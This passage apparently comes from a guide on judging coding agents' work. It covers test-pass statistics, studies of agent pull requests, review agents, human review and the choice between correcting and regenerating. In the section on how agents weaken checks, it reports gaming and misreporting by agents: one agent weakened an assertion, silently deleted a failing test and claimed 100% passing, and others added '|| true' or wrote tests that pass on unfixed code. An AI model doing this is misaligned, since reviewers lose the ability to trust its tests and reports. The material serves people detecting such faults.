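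Security scanners look for passwords left in the code, packages with known flaws, and dangerous patterns such as inserting a customer's text directly into a database query. A scanner might have flagged the new checkout rule if it built its query that way, but it would not flag a discount code that expires six hours early.

The last check is a review agent, which uses a language model to read the diff and comment on it. The shop doesn't use one, but it would have had the best chance of finding the fault in attempt A, because it can search the rest of the repository. GitHub suggests instructing Copilot's reviewer to point out new utility functions so that someone can look for duplicates. Claude Code's `/simplify` command starts several agents to review the changed code, partly for missed chances to reuse existing code. Either might have found the old date function. The task description for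 attempt A didn't mention Chicago time, so the reviewer would still have had to work out that it was the right choice.

### What a pass shows

Suppose that a share *p* of an agent's attempts at a certain kind of task is good. Good attempts pass the checks with probability *s*, and bad attempts pass with probability *f*. Then a share *ps* of all attempts is good and passes, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* is bad and passes. The chance that a passing attempt is good is therefore

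*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Some good attempts fail the checks, so *s* is usually below 1. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written to validate one specific change can be too strict for other valid solutions.

The table uses *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.30, and imagines 100 attempts at each kind of task.

| Share of attempts that are good (*p*) | Good attempts that pass | Bad attempts that pass | Chance that a passing attempt is good |
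|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57 | 12 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 28.5 | 21 | 58% |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 27 | 26% |

The checks are the same in every row. On the hardest task, most of the attempts that pass are bad because many more of the attempts are bad to begin with.

This matters for anyone who has an agent repeat a hard task until the checks pass. With *p* = 0.1, slightly more than a third of attempts pass, so the process takes fewer than three attempts on average, but the attempt that passes is bad about three times in four. Besides the cost of the extra attempts, there is a danger that the programmer will mistake a pass after repeated failures for a success.

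The calculation treats attempts as independent, but an agent that reads the test failures and keeps editing may improve its code or may only fit it to the tests it can see. *SpecBench* (2026) checked for this difference by hiding some tests from the agents. Both strong and weak models scored close to full marks on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap was smaller for stronger models but did not disappear for any of them.

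A pass multiplies the odds that an attempt is good by *s*/*f*, which is about 3.2 in this example. On the hardest task, an attempt that passes would probably be good only if *f* fell below about 0.11. Adding a second check with the same error rates would be enough if the two checks made unrelated mistakes, because only 9% of bad attempts would then pass both. But tests and code from the same agent often share mistakes. The programmer can also raise *p*, for example by splitting the task into easier parts or writing a better specification.

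### How often passing code turns out to be bad

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is the best-known attempt to measure how often maintainers would reject agents' patches that pass automated tests. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real GitHub issues with tests that decide whether an agent has solved each one. METR, which evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 agent patches without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for that strictness, METR found that about half of the agents' test-passing patches would not be merged.

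Some of the rejected patches did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions, faults that tests seldom measure. Unlike human contributors, the agents could not respond to the reviews. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the figure of one half describes an earlier generation of agents.

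Later work has used stricter tests in place of maintainers. One set of these, SWE-ABS, covers the same benchmark. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports its own count from SWE-ABS's published results, in which the stricter tests reject 18.6% of 14,446 patches that had passed the ordinary ones. That is much lower than METR's figure, but these tests check only what the code does, and a maintainer can also reject code for being hard to maintain.

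Some faults appear only after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by agents and compared them with human ones in the same repositories. The odds that a merge later needed a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans. At merge time, the pull requests that would need fixing looked almost the same as the rest. The clearest warning sign was the number of commits the work had taken.

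### How agents weaken the checks

An agent that has to make tests pass can do so by changing the tests. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes an agent assigned to repair failing tests. One test required a value to equal 5, and after several tries the agent replaced that requirement with a weaker one. When it could not get another test to pass, it removed the test without saying so and reported that 100% of the remaining tests passed. GitHub warns that agents may also skip the style check or add `|| true` to a test command, which makes the command report success even when tests fail.

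Deleted tests are easy to see in a diff, and they may not be the most common problem. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests involving agents with 95,759 others from the same 391 Java repositories. Those involving agents added tests more often, and the odds that they deleted any were 23% to 49% lower. The study covers only merged work, so it leaves out any deletions that led reviewers to reject a pull request.

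New tests can be too weak to detect anything. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), researchers checked agents' tests by breaking the code on purpose. For one task, they replaced the whole body of a function that handles email with a line that returns 0. GPT-5.4's test covered a case where the correct result was also 0, so the test still passed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' performance fixes in real projects and found that, in 17 of 28 merged fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the unfixed code.

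Agents also use mocks heavily. These are simple stand-ins for parts of a program, such as its database. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. A mock makes a test faster and easier to write. But tests for the discount codes that used a mock database would pass even if the real one had no expiry column.

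How weak agents' tests are overall is less clear. Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, searched 86,156 changes to test files for assertions, the lines that compare a result with the expected one. They classed 80.2% of the changes as having weak assertions or none. But many of these changes were edits to existing files, which may already have had good assertions that the search did not cover. Among new files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The data end in July 2025. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) compared agents' assertions with human ones and found the agents' somewhat weaker.

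*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 50.4% of agents' pull requests that changed testable code did not touch the tests. Existing tests ran only 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python, so a pass is no evidence that the other changed lines work.

### Keeping the checks independent

One remedy is to stop the agent from editing existing tests. *Introducing Consort* (2026), which describes a system that makes agents write tests first, mentions proposals to treat tests as unchangeable for this reason. A programmer could set up a hook that blocks edits to the test folder, or have the CI service restore the main branch's test files before it runs them. But some tasks require changes to old tests. If the shop decided that every discount code must have an expiry date, any test that creates a code without one would have to change.

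Another remedy is to write the tests first and confirm that they fail before writing the code. GitHub advises reviewers to require a new test that fails on the old code. That check would have exposed the 17 sets of tests in *Merged, Not Measured*, but not the error in attempt A. The old checkout program never rejects expired codes, so a test that requires it to reject one at midnight UTC fails on the old code and passes on the new. A test that fails first is sensitive to the change, but its expected result can still be wrong. Someone who knew the shop's hours would have had to supply the expected expiry time, ideally before the agent wrote any code that the test could be based on.

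A person should review changes to tests separately from the rest of the diff, no matter who writes the tests. GitHub recommends checking the CI settings and test configuration before any application code. If an agent has removed, renamed or skipped a test, or lowered the required test coverage, the reviewer should ask for an explicit reason before going further. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* likewise recommends that a person approve any change to an assertion or to the set of tests that run.

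### Review by a second model

Review agents can comment on problems that no test covers, but early data on their effect look discouraging. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) studied pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' work on GitHub. Their main comparison covers 2,456 pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or rejection.

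| Who commented | Pull requests | Merged | Closed without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only review agents | 281 | 45.20% | 34.88% |
| Only people | 1,176 | 68.37% | 21.60% |
| Both, mostly agents | 117 | 63.25% | 14.53% |
| Both equally | 604 | 61.09% | 21.19% |
| Both, mostly people | 278 | 67.99% | 14.75% |

The gap of 23 percentage points between the first two rows does not show that review agents make a merge less likely, and Chowdhury and colleagues caution that correlation does not imply causation. None of the pull requests with only agent reviewers had a formal approval, so a person still had to decide whether to merge them. A pull request that interested nobody would get no human comments and would probably not be merged either, whatever the agent wrote. The study also counts security scanners as review agents, and these comment mainly when they find a possible problem. GitHub's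 own scanner had commented on 36 of the 98 abandoned pull requests in the first row.

They also suggest that noisy comments contribute to abandonment. In 59 of the 98 abandoned pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained keywords for serious problems such as crashes or security flaws. But they did not do the same count for merged pull requests, whose comments may have been just as noisy.

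Developers do act on many of these comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments by review agents in 341 Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. People can mark a comment as resolved without changing any code, so these figures probably overstate how useful the comments were. Comments were most likely to be resolved if they included replacement code that the developer could apply directly. When developers argued with a comment, the most common reason was that the code was intentional, followed by the agent being wrong.

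Acting on comments may not make the code better overall. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. Reviews that involved agents tended to reach a decision faster, but their quality was no better.

A supervisor can also use a review agent more strictly, to accept or reject each attempt. Shen and colleagues tested three current Claude models on 90 patches to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but 55 were wrong according to the stronger tests and a later check of every label. Each model reviewed each patch at three levels of effort, and every combination of model and effort level accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches. At high effort, Opus 5.5 accepted 25 of the 55 wrong patches and rejected only 2 of the 35 correct ones.

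In the formula, this gives *s* = 0.94 and *f* = 0.45. If half of the incoming patches are wrong, 67.5% of those that Opus accepts are correct. The patches had already passed tests, so these rates also roughly indicate what a review would add after the tests in the earlier example. On the hardest task, 26% of passing attempts were good. After a review by Opus, about 42% of the accepted attempts would be good, so most would still be bad.

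The true value of *f* may be lower, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches the original issue may not have required the behaviour that the stronger test checks. Some of the supposed mistakes could therefore have been reasonable decisions. Asking the same reviewer again is unlikely to help much, since Opus gave the same verdict in all 20 repeated reviews.

Review agents do better when they only have to list possible bugs, and they have improved quickly. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each containing a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 named the bug in its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, at an average cost of $2.97. Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. The benchmark does not penalise false alarms, so a human reviewer may have to read several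 unhelpful comments to find the one that matters.

Review agents did worse in *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where even the strongest found only about a third of the known defects. The two benchmarks use different bugs and agents, so a team can't tell from comparing them which figure to expect. Yang and colleagues also found that performance fell by up to 25.5% in two large company repositories, partly because fewer of the bugs there were visible in the diff alone. Agents also missed more bugs when the diff was large or mixed several kinds of change.

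Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in the open-source set before merging, but that proportion reflects how the researchers assembled the set. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs those reviewers missed, so together they would have caught 82.1% of the set's bugs. The agents were better than people at finding severe bugs and reliability problems, but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, such as a second function for working out when a day ends.

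## How people review agent-written changes

Even when an attempt passes every automated check, a reviewer still has four things to settle before accepting it:

- **Whether it solves the right problem.** In one case from *Merged, Not Measured*, Copilot added caching to a graphics mod for the game Skyrim. A reviewer asked how much this would save in practice. Copilot conceded that the gains were much smaller than it had first described, and the pull request closed four hours after it opened.
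- **Whether it fits the existing code.** Copilot wrote a new service for the Git program GitButler that stored users' names and email addresses for 30 seconds, so that the program would not keep looking them up. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had caching.
- **Whether it is correct in cases that no test covers.** An agent gave a Java library a faster way to look up keys. The new code could miss keys that a program had inserted in descending order, but the maintainers merged it and had to fix it later.
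- **Whether it is worth maintaining.** Someone has to read and update the code for as long as it stays in the project. Among agents' performance fixes, deletions typically made up 26% of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15% in rejected ones. Maintainers may prefer changes that replace code to changes that only add it.

### Reviewing attempt A

The programmer reads the task description first, then the diff, and the agent's summary last. Suppose the summary of attempt A is "Discount codes now expire at the end of their last valid day. All tests pass." Someone who starts with the summary may read the diff looking for matching code, and will find it. They may not think to check the time zone, because the summary doesn't mention one.

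Before opening the diff, the programmer lists what it should contain: a script that adds the column, a new condition in the checkout program and some tests. The diff contains all of these, plus a function that works out when a day ends. The programmer did not expect this function and wonders whether the shop's code already has one that does the same job.

Searching for the new function's name finds only the new function, because the agent made up the name. Searching for words that any version would probably contain, such as "midnight" or "timezone", works better, and `git grep -i` does this across all tracked files. The programmer can also look at other code with the same need. The shop's sales report totals sales by day, which depends on when each day ends, and its code calls the old function.

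The programmer then works through one date in both functions and finds the time zone error. A customer who enters a code at eight in the evening on its last valid day should get the discount, but the checkout program will reject the code, and no test covers this case.

Reviewers report relying more on their own reasoning through critical cases when an agent wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough*. For agents' pull requests, 55.2% counted this reasoning as sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for pull requests written by people.

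The second function would be a nuisance even if it used Chicago time. If the shop later decided that its business day ends at 2 a.m., someone would have to change both functions and might not know there were two.

Finally, the programmer compares the summary with the diff, looking for claims that no code supports and for code that the summary leaves out, such as the new function in attempt A.

Reviewers of real projects point to existing code in this way. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, used a program to search 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests for names of files, functions and other items that already existed outside the change. It found them in 6.5% of the comments. One comment read, in full, "Use rootedParentOf util function." The true share is probably higher, because in a check of 600 comments the program missed about four in ten such references on agents'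 pull requests. These references were more common in larger repositories, on both agents' and people's pull requests.

### How much review takes place

Most pull requests on GitHub have no recorded human review, whether agents or people wrote them. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) used the AIDev collection to compare the two groups in repositories that had both, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*.

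| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests (9,616) | People's pull requests (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only by agents | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| At least one person took part | 30.1% | 30.8% |

The first two rows add up to 69.9% for agents and 69.2% for people. The figure was 84.0% across all 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories, but there is no matching set of human work to compare it with.

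Reviews of human and agent pull requests differed more in kind than in number. People reviewed 16.5% of the human pull requests without any help from agents, compared with 5.7% of the agents' pull requests. Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing style check, made up 25.9% of people's comments on agents' pull requests and 1.6% of their comments on human ones.

People may spend longer reviewing code when an agent wrote it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could come from closer scrutiny or from code that needed more correction.

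GitHub's records leave out a lot of review. A maintainer can read a diff carefully and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues had to count any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it. They also could not detect reading done before the pull request was opened. A programmer who uses Codex or Claude Code normally opens the pull request under their own account, and may already have read every line in the agent's review screen.

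Sometimes the records do reflect a lack of attention. *Merged, Not Measured* looked at 306 performance fixes that programmers got from their own agents and merged themselves. They merged 209 within an hour, and 97% of those had no human comment. In one of these fast merges, Codex was supposed to make an audio player store its calculated frequencies so that zooming would not recalculate them. The owner merged the 19-line change after four minutes. The code checked for a stored copy but never saved one, so the player kept recalculating.

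The records can also overstate human review. In the repository of crewAI, a framework for building agents, 220 of 283 pull requests by agents had a comment posted from a maintainer's account but labeled as the work of "a crew of AI Agents". A count based on account names would treat these comments as human reviews.

Agents' work is also hard to separate from people's. *AgenTag* (2026) found explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of the pull requests labelled as human in AIDev. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 mislabelled pull requests before their comparison, but programmers who used an agent without leaving any sign of it would still count as human authors.

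Review rates also depend on who submits the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research repositories, pull requests made with AI were less likely to be formally reviewed by another person, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor. For people the study calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

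### Where agents' pull requests stop

Agents' pull requests fall behind people's at the point of approval. *Merged, Not Measured* tracked 1,059 pull requests by agents, nearly all by Devin, and 953 by people, opened in five repositories in the first half of 2025. It also tracked 358 closed performance fixes from a wider set of projects. In the table, a third party is anyone using an account other than the author's.

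| Stage | Agents, all work | People, all work | Agents, performance fixes | People, performance fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party reviewed or commented | 89% | 95% | 52% | 59% |
| Third party approved | 35% | 53% | 24% | 41% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% | 95% | 94% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% | – | – |
| Merged overall | 41% | 80% | 40% | 79% |

Once a third party had approved a pull request, it was almost always merged, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Differences in approval rates between human and agent pull requests account for less than half of the difference in merge rates. Most of the rest comes from people merging their own work without approval, which an agent's bot account usually cannot do. If unapproved human pull requests had been merged as rarely as unapproved agent ones, the human merge rate would have been about 57% instead of 80%. Someone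 other than the author merged 39% of agent pull requests and 35% of human ones.

The gap in approvals remained after the researchers adjusted for the repository, the size of the change and the author's standing in the project. They did not compare the quality of the code, so the gap cannot be taken as a measure of bias. Agents have also improved since early 2025.

Approval rates also depend on each project's habits. At the data company Airbyte, third parties approved 72 of 169 pull requests from agents but only 17 of 162 from humans, because people usually merged their own work without waiting. In crewAI's repository, third parties approved 31 of 283 pull requests from agents and 205 of 284 from humans.

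One pair of crewAI pull requests suggests that agent-written changes sometimes go unmerged for reasons other than their code. Devin proposed deleting two lines that, by its account, duplicated results in the text sent to a language model. The only response was an AI-written review from a maintainer's account, and after eight days Devin closed the pull request for inactivity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. A colleague approved the change in seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

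### Reasons for rejection

Often nobody records why an agent's pull request was turned down. Of 480 rejected performance fixes in *Merged, Not Measured*, 61% had no stated reason. The most common stated reasons were inactivity (9%), faulty code (8%), an unwelcome design (6%), doubts that the change made anything faster (6%) and replacement by another change (5%). Someone asked for a performance measurement in only 3% of the rejections.

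Many of these pull requests were abandoned. More than a third of the rejections came within a day and without any human comment, while about a quarter took at least a week. Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days without activity. It closed 37 of the performance fixes this way, 26 of which had no human comments. These closures count as rejections in the data, though it may be that nobody looked at the changes.

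Studies of agents' work in general report different reasons for rejection depending on which rejected pull requests they examine. Farrag summarises a study by Ehsani and colleagues in which people classified rejected pull requests by hand. The main causes were abandonment by reviewers, duplicate work, and failing builds or tests. Hindi and colleagues found that functional failures were the most common problem among rejected pull requests with review comments, but most rejected pull requests in their study had no comments on specific lines. Faulty code may look like the main cause among pull requests with comments partly because reviewers are more likely to comment on a bug than on a change that doesn't interest them.

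A reviewer who closes a pull request can avoid adding to this confusion by explaining why in one sentence. The programmer can then include the reason in the task description for the next attempt.

### Does clean-looking code lower scrutiny?

Agents' code is usually tidy and passes its tests, which could lead reviewers to miss deeper problems. Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, argue that this happens with duplicated code. They measured duplication in 617 pull requests from crewAI's repository. For each pull request, they used a model to turn every function into a vector, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. They then calculated

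MRS = max over *f* of ( max over *g* of cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*)) )

where *f* is any function that the pull request adds, *g* is any function that already existed, and cos measures how closely their vectors point in the same direction. The score is therefore the similarity of the closest match between a new function and an old one. In attempt A, the closest match would probably be between the two date functions. A tool that compares the text of the code could miss this pair if the agent had written its version differently.

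The average similarity score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, where 1 is an exact match. Agents' functions therefore tend to resemble existing ones more closely, but both averages are too far below 1 to show how many were real duplicates.

Huang and colleagues also used a model to classify the emotions in review comments on 3,858 pull requests from popular Python projects. Comments on agents' work were more often neutral, joyful or sad, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers concluded that agents' code looks plausible enough to hide its redundancy, and that reviewers may become less vigilant.

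That conclusion goes beyond the data. Reviewers can be polite and thorough at once, and may see little point in getting angry with a program. The researchers did not check whether reviewers noticed the duplicates. The low approval rate for agents in crewAI's repository makes it unlikely that reviewers there were generally too lenient. The researchers excluded bots' comments but not AI-written comments from human accounts, so some of the positive tone may have come from crewAI's own review agents.

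Reviewers say they are stricter with agents. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 64.9% reported less initial trust in agents' pull requests, and 61.1% said they required more evidence. The share who would block approval if they were still uncertain was 19.4% for human work and 43.9% for agents' work. But people may not review the way they say they do. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey that made a similar comparison, warns that always asking about human pull requests first may have affected the answers.

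Controlled experiments avoid that problem by showing people the same code under different labels. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all the code, but some passages were labelled as an AI tool's work for half of the participants and unlabelled for the rest. Participants spent longer looking at labelled passages, up to 60% longer for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the experiment did not measure how many the participants found.

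In a larger experiment, telling reviewers whether the author had used AI made no detectable difference to their ratings of the code or its author, or to the number of comments they left. The experiment, reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each, with a randomly assigned note about AI use. The engineers rated the same code lower when it supposedly came from a junior colleague. Almost all of them used AI to write code themselves, and the named author was always a person, so the results may not apply to work that an agent submits on its own.

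In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of security fixes, all written by language models. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes. Most ignored this, but some switched to the supposedly human-written one. Participants also preferred fixes that made clear how they removed the vulnerability. That preference is sensible, but it means a wrong fix with a clear explanation might be persuasive.

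None of these experiments varied how polished the code looked, so they don't test Huang and colleagues' explanation. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Singh and others, described by Rahman and colleagues, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed revisions. Labelling a revision as human or AI work had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Reviewers have good reason to ask for a smaller or simpler change, whoever wrote it.

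### A merge as a measure of quality

Many studies treat a merge as a sign that an agent's code was good. *Merged, Not Measured* tested this by running 30 merged performance fixes and comparing the software's speed before and after. Eighteen made the software faster and met any figure the agent had claimed, and three made it faster but by less than claimed. The other nine made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed what the software did in ways their descriptions did not mention.

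Rejection wasn't a reliable sign of a bad fix either. The researchers ran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions reported a measurement, and confirmed the claimed improvement fully in six and partly in four. One rejected fix cut a chart's redraws by a factor of 37. But two of these ten fixes broke something else, so a reviewer could have been right to reject them. The tests for merged and rejected fixes differed too much to show whether maintainers were choosing the better ones.

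Whether an agent's work is merged also depends on the repository. Maintainers accepted 33% of the performance fixes in repositories that had previously merged at most 40% of agents' pull requests, and 84% in repositories that had merged more than 90%. Fixes that included changes to tests were accepted no more often than fixes without them. Maintainers' decisions about human work are similarly inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had already merged.

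Projects revert some agents' merged changes much more often than others'. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and found that projects later reverted 6.1% of Codex's, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. These figures are compatible with the earlier finding that agents' merges are more likely to need a later fix, because a project can repair a faulty change without reverting it.

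## Correcting a bad result or discarding it and starting again

When a review finds a serious fault, the programmer can edit the code by hand, ask the agent to correct it, or discard the attempt and start again. The best choice depends on how long each option takes and how likely it is to work, and the programmer usually has to guess both. The evidence mostly favours trying one specific correction first and, if that fails, starting again with a better task description.

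### What users do with agents' code

SWE-chat is a public collection of coding-agent sessions from developers who installed Entire, an open-source tool that stores each session and links it to the resulting commits. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) replayed the agents' edits in order, recorded which lines each agent had written, and checked which of those lines were in the final commit.

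In one study, 59.4% of the lines agents wrote survived into a commit. Agents rewrote about 8% themselves, typically after the user had asked for a change. Users deleted 29.8%, far more than the roughly 3% they overwrote with their own code. In a manual check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in the commit in any form.

The April 2026 version of the dataset had a survival rate of only 44.3%. Agents may have improved, but the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and the share of sessions that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%.

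SWE-chat also leaves out sessions in which the user discarded everything the agent wrote, because they produce no commit, so the true survival rate is probably lower. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The survival figures cover only the 47.7% of sessions whose lines the researchers could match clearly to commits.

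In Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, according to a language model's labels. Corrections do not always help. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong animation setting after the user had repeatedly pointed out the mistake.

In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), Watanabe and colleagues found that 45.1% of the merged Claude Code pull requests they studied had been revised before merging.

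Code may cost less when the user and the agent both write it than when the agent writes nearly all of it. When both wrote committed code, the median model cost was $0.92 per 100 committed lines, compared with $2.71 when the agent wrote more than 99% of them. The median session time per 100 committed lines was also shorter, at 5.5 minutes compared with 10.7. But these times omit any coding the user did before or after the session, so they don't show that editing by hand is faster overall.

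### The "slot machine" advice

Anthropic interviewed its own staff for a 2025 booklet, *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*. The data science and machine learning engineering teams recommend treating the agent like a slot machine. They save their work, let the agent run for 30 minutes, then accept the result or start again. They say starting over often works better than trying to fix the agent's mistakes, but the booklet has no figures to support this.

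These teams describe using the method for merge conflicts and for reorganising code in ways too complicated for an editor's automatic tools. Such tasks probably suit it because the programmer can describe them briefly and the existing tests can often show whether the code still works. A new feature, such as discount codes that expire, depends more on requirements the agent cannot find in the code.

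Other teams in the booklet work differently. The reinforcement learning engineering team reports that Claude Code gets small and medium-sized changes right on the first try about one-third of the time. When it fails, the team guides the agent more closely or intervenes manually. The API Knowledge team advises iterating with the agent as a partner rather than expecting a perfect solution at once. Engineers who build Claude Code let it write prototypes unattended, review them when they are about 80% complete, and make the final refinements themselves.

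The one-third figure is an informal estimate for models from 2025. A programmer can get a more useful figure by counting how many recent attempts at similar tasks were acceptable without changes.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose that an attempt takes *c* minutes to generate and *r* minutes to judge, and that each attempt has the same chance *p* of success regardless of what happened before. It then takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get a good one, so the average cost of regenerating until one succeeds is

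(*c* + *r*) / *p*

A correction takes *d* minutes, including the time to describe the fault, wait for the agent and check the new diff. If each correction has a chance *q* of making the code acceptable, the average cost of sending the agent back until it succeeds is

*d* / *q*

The table assumes that generating and judging an attempt takes 15 minutes in total, that one attempt in three succeeds, and that a correction takes 10 minutes.

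| What the programmer does | Average time if *q* = 0.2 | Average time if *q* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerate until an attempt succeeds | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Send back until a correction succeeds | 50 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Send back once, then regenerate if that fails | 46 minutes | 37 minutes |

A single correction is worth trying if *q* is greater than *dp*/(*c* + *r*), which is about 0.22 here. The programmer doesn't have to estimate *q* precisely, because trying one correction adds only a minute on average if *q* is 0.2, and saves eight minutes if it is 0.4.

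Later corrections may be less likely to succeed. The first correction deals with a fault the reviewer has just identified. If it fails, the reviewer may have misunderstood the cause, or the agent may be unable to make the change. If the first correction has a 40% chance of success but the second only 20%, the programmer should discard the result and start again after one failure.

Editing by hand takes a more predictable amount of time. A 20-minute manual fix would beat every option in the table. Manual editing is also the obvious choice when explaining a change would take as long as making it, such as when one number is wrong. The programmer should commit the edit before giving the agent more work, in case the agent overwrites it.

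The model counts a minute of waiting the same as a minute of work. Suppose only 5 of the 15 minutes for a new attempt need the programmer's attention, compared with 6 of the 10 minutes for a correction. Regenerating then takes 15 minutes of attention on average, while sending the code back for correction takes 30 minutes if *q* is 0.2 and 15 if it is 0.4. This makes regenerating more attractive to someone who has other work to do while the agent runs. The model also assumes that the programmer can recognise a good attempt. If they can't, repeated attempts give bad code more chances to pass, as they do with automated checks.

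The programmer already knew what was wrong with attempt A. A new task description that named the existing date function and specified Chicago time might have raised *p* to 0.8, so regenerating would take about 19 minutes on average. A 10-minute correction would be the better first step if its chance of success was above 53%. But the programmer would also have to look for leftover uses of UTC throughout the code and tests. If the correction then took 15 minutes, it would need an 80% chance of success. Discarding the attempt was reasonable only because the mistake had spread.

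### When repeated attempts fail

In practice, attempts at the same task are not independent. If an agent fails because the task description leaves out the time zone, it is likely to fail again for the same reason, so each failure is evidence that *p* is low.

Suppose the programmer knows nothing about *p* at first and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability of *k* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is higher when *p* is low. Averaging over the possible values of *p* gives the estimated chance that the next attempt will succeed:

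∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*k* d*p* = 1 / (*k* + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. The estimate starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two and 1/5 after three. Under the same assumption, the average number of attempts needed for a success is infinite, because some tasks have almost no chance of succeeding. Anyone who plans to keep retrying should therefore set a limit in advance.

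Results from real agents suggest that retrying without changes can be even less promising. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in which agents tried to resolve software issues, often several times each. They measured how strongly attempts at the same issue tended to share an outcome, from 0 (no tendency) to 1 (always). The four combinations of model and harness scored between 0.71 and 0.82.

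If *m* is the average success rate across all tasks and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same task, the chance that a second attempt succeeds after the first has failed is *m*(1 − *ρ*). With *m* = 1/3 and *ρ* = 0.8, that chance is about 7%. A programmer who assumed that the attempts were independent would expect 33%.

The 7% figure is for an unchanged retry, and the models in these runs were not the strongest available. Each run was also judged only by tests. A reviewer may reject code for reasons that vary more between attempts, such as unnecessary complexity, and a retry would then have a better chance.

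After one or two failures, the programmer should change something before trying again, for example by adding the missing requirement, correcting the plan, splitting the task or using a stronger model. Likewise, if two corrections have failed, a third based on the same diagnosis is unlikely to work.

### How agents recover from mistakes

A correction's chance of working depends partly on when the agent went wrong and how well it can recover. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks, of which 1,184 failed. The runs used seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with three harnesses. A language model drafted the labels, and two people checked each failed run.

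For each failed run, the researchers identified three steps: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median decisive error came at step 7, the median point of no recovery at about step 12, and the median first visible sign at about step 16, in runs with a median length of 27 steps. Agents had therefore often done a good deal of work based on a mistake before any sign of it appeared.

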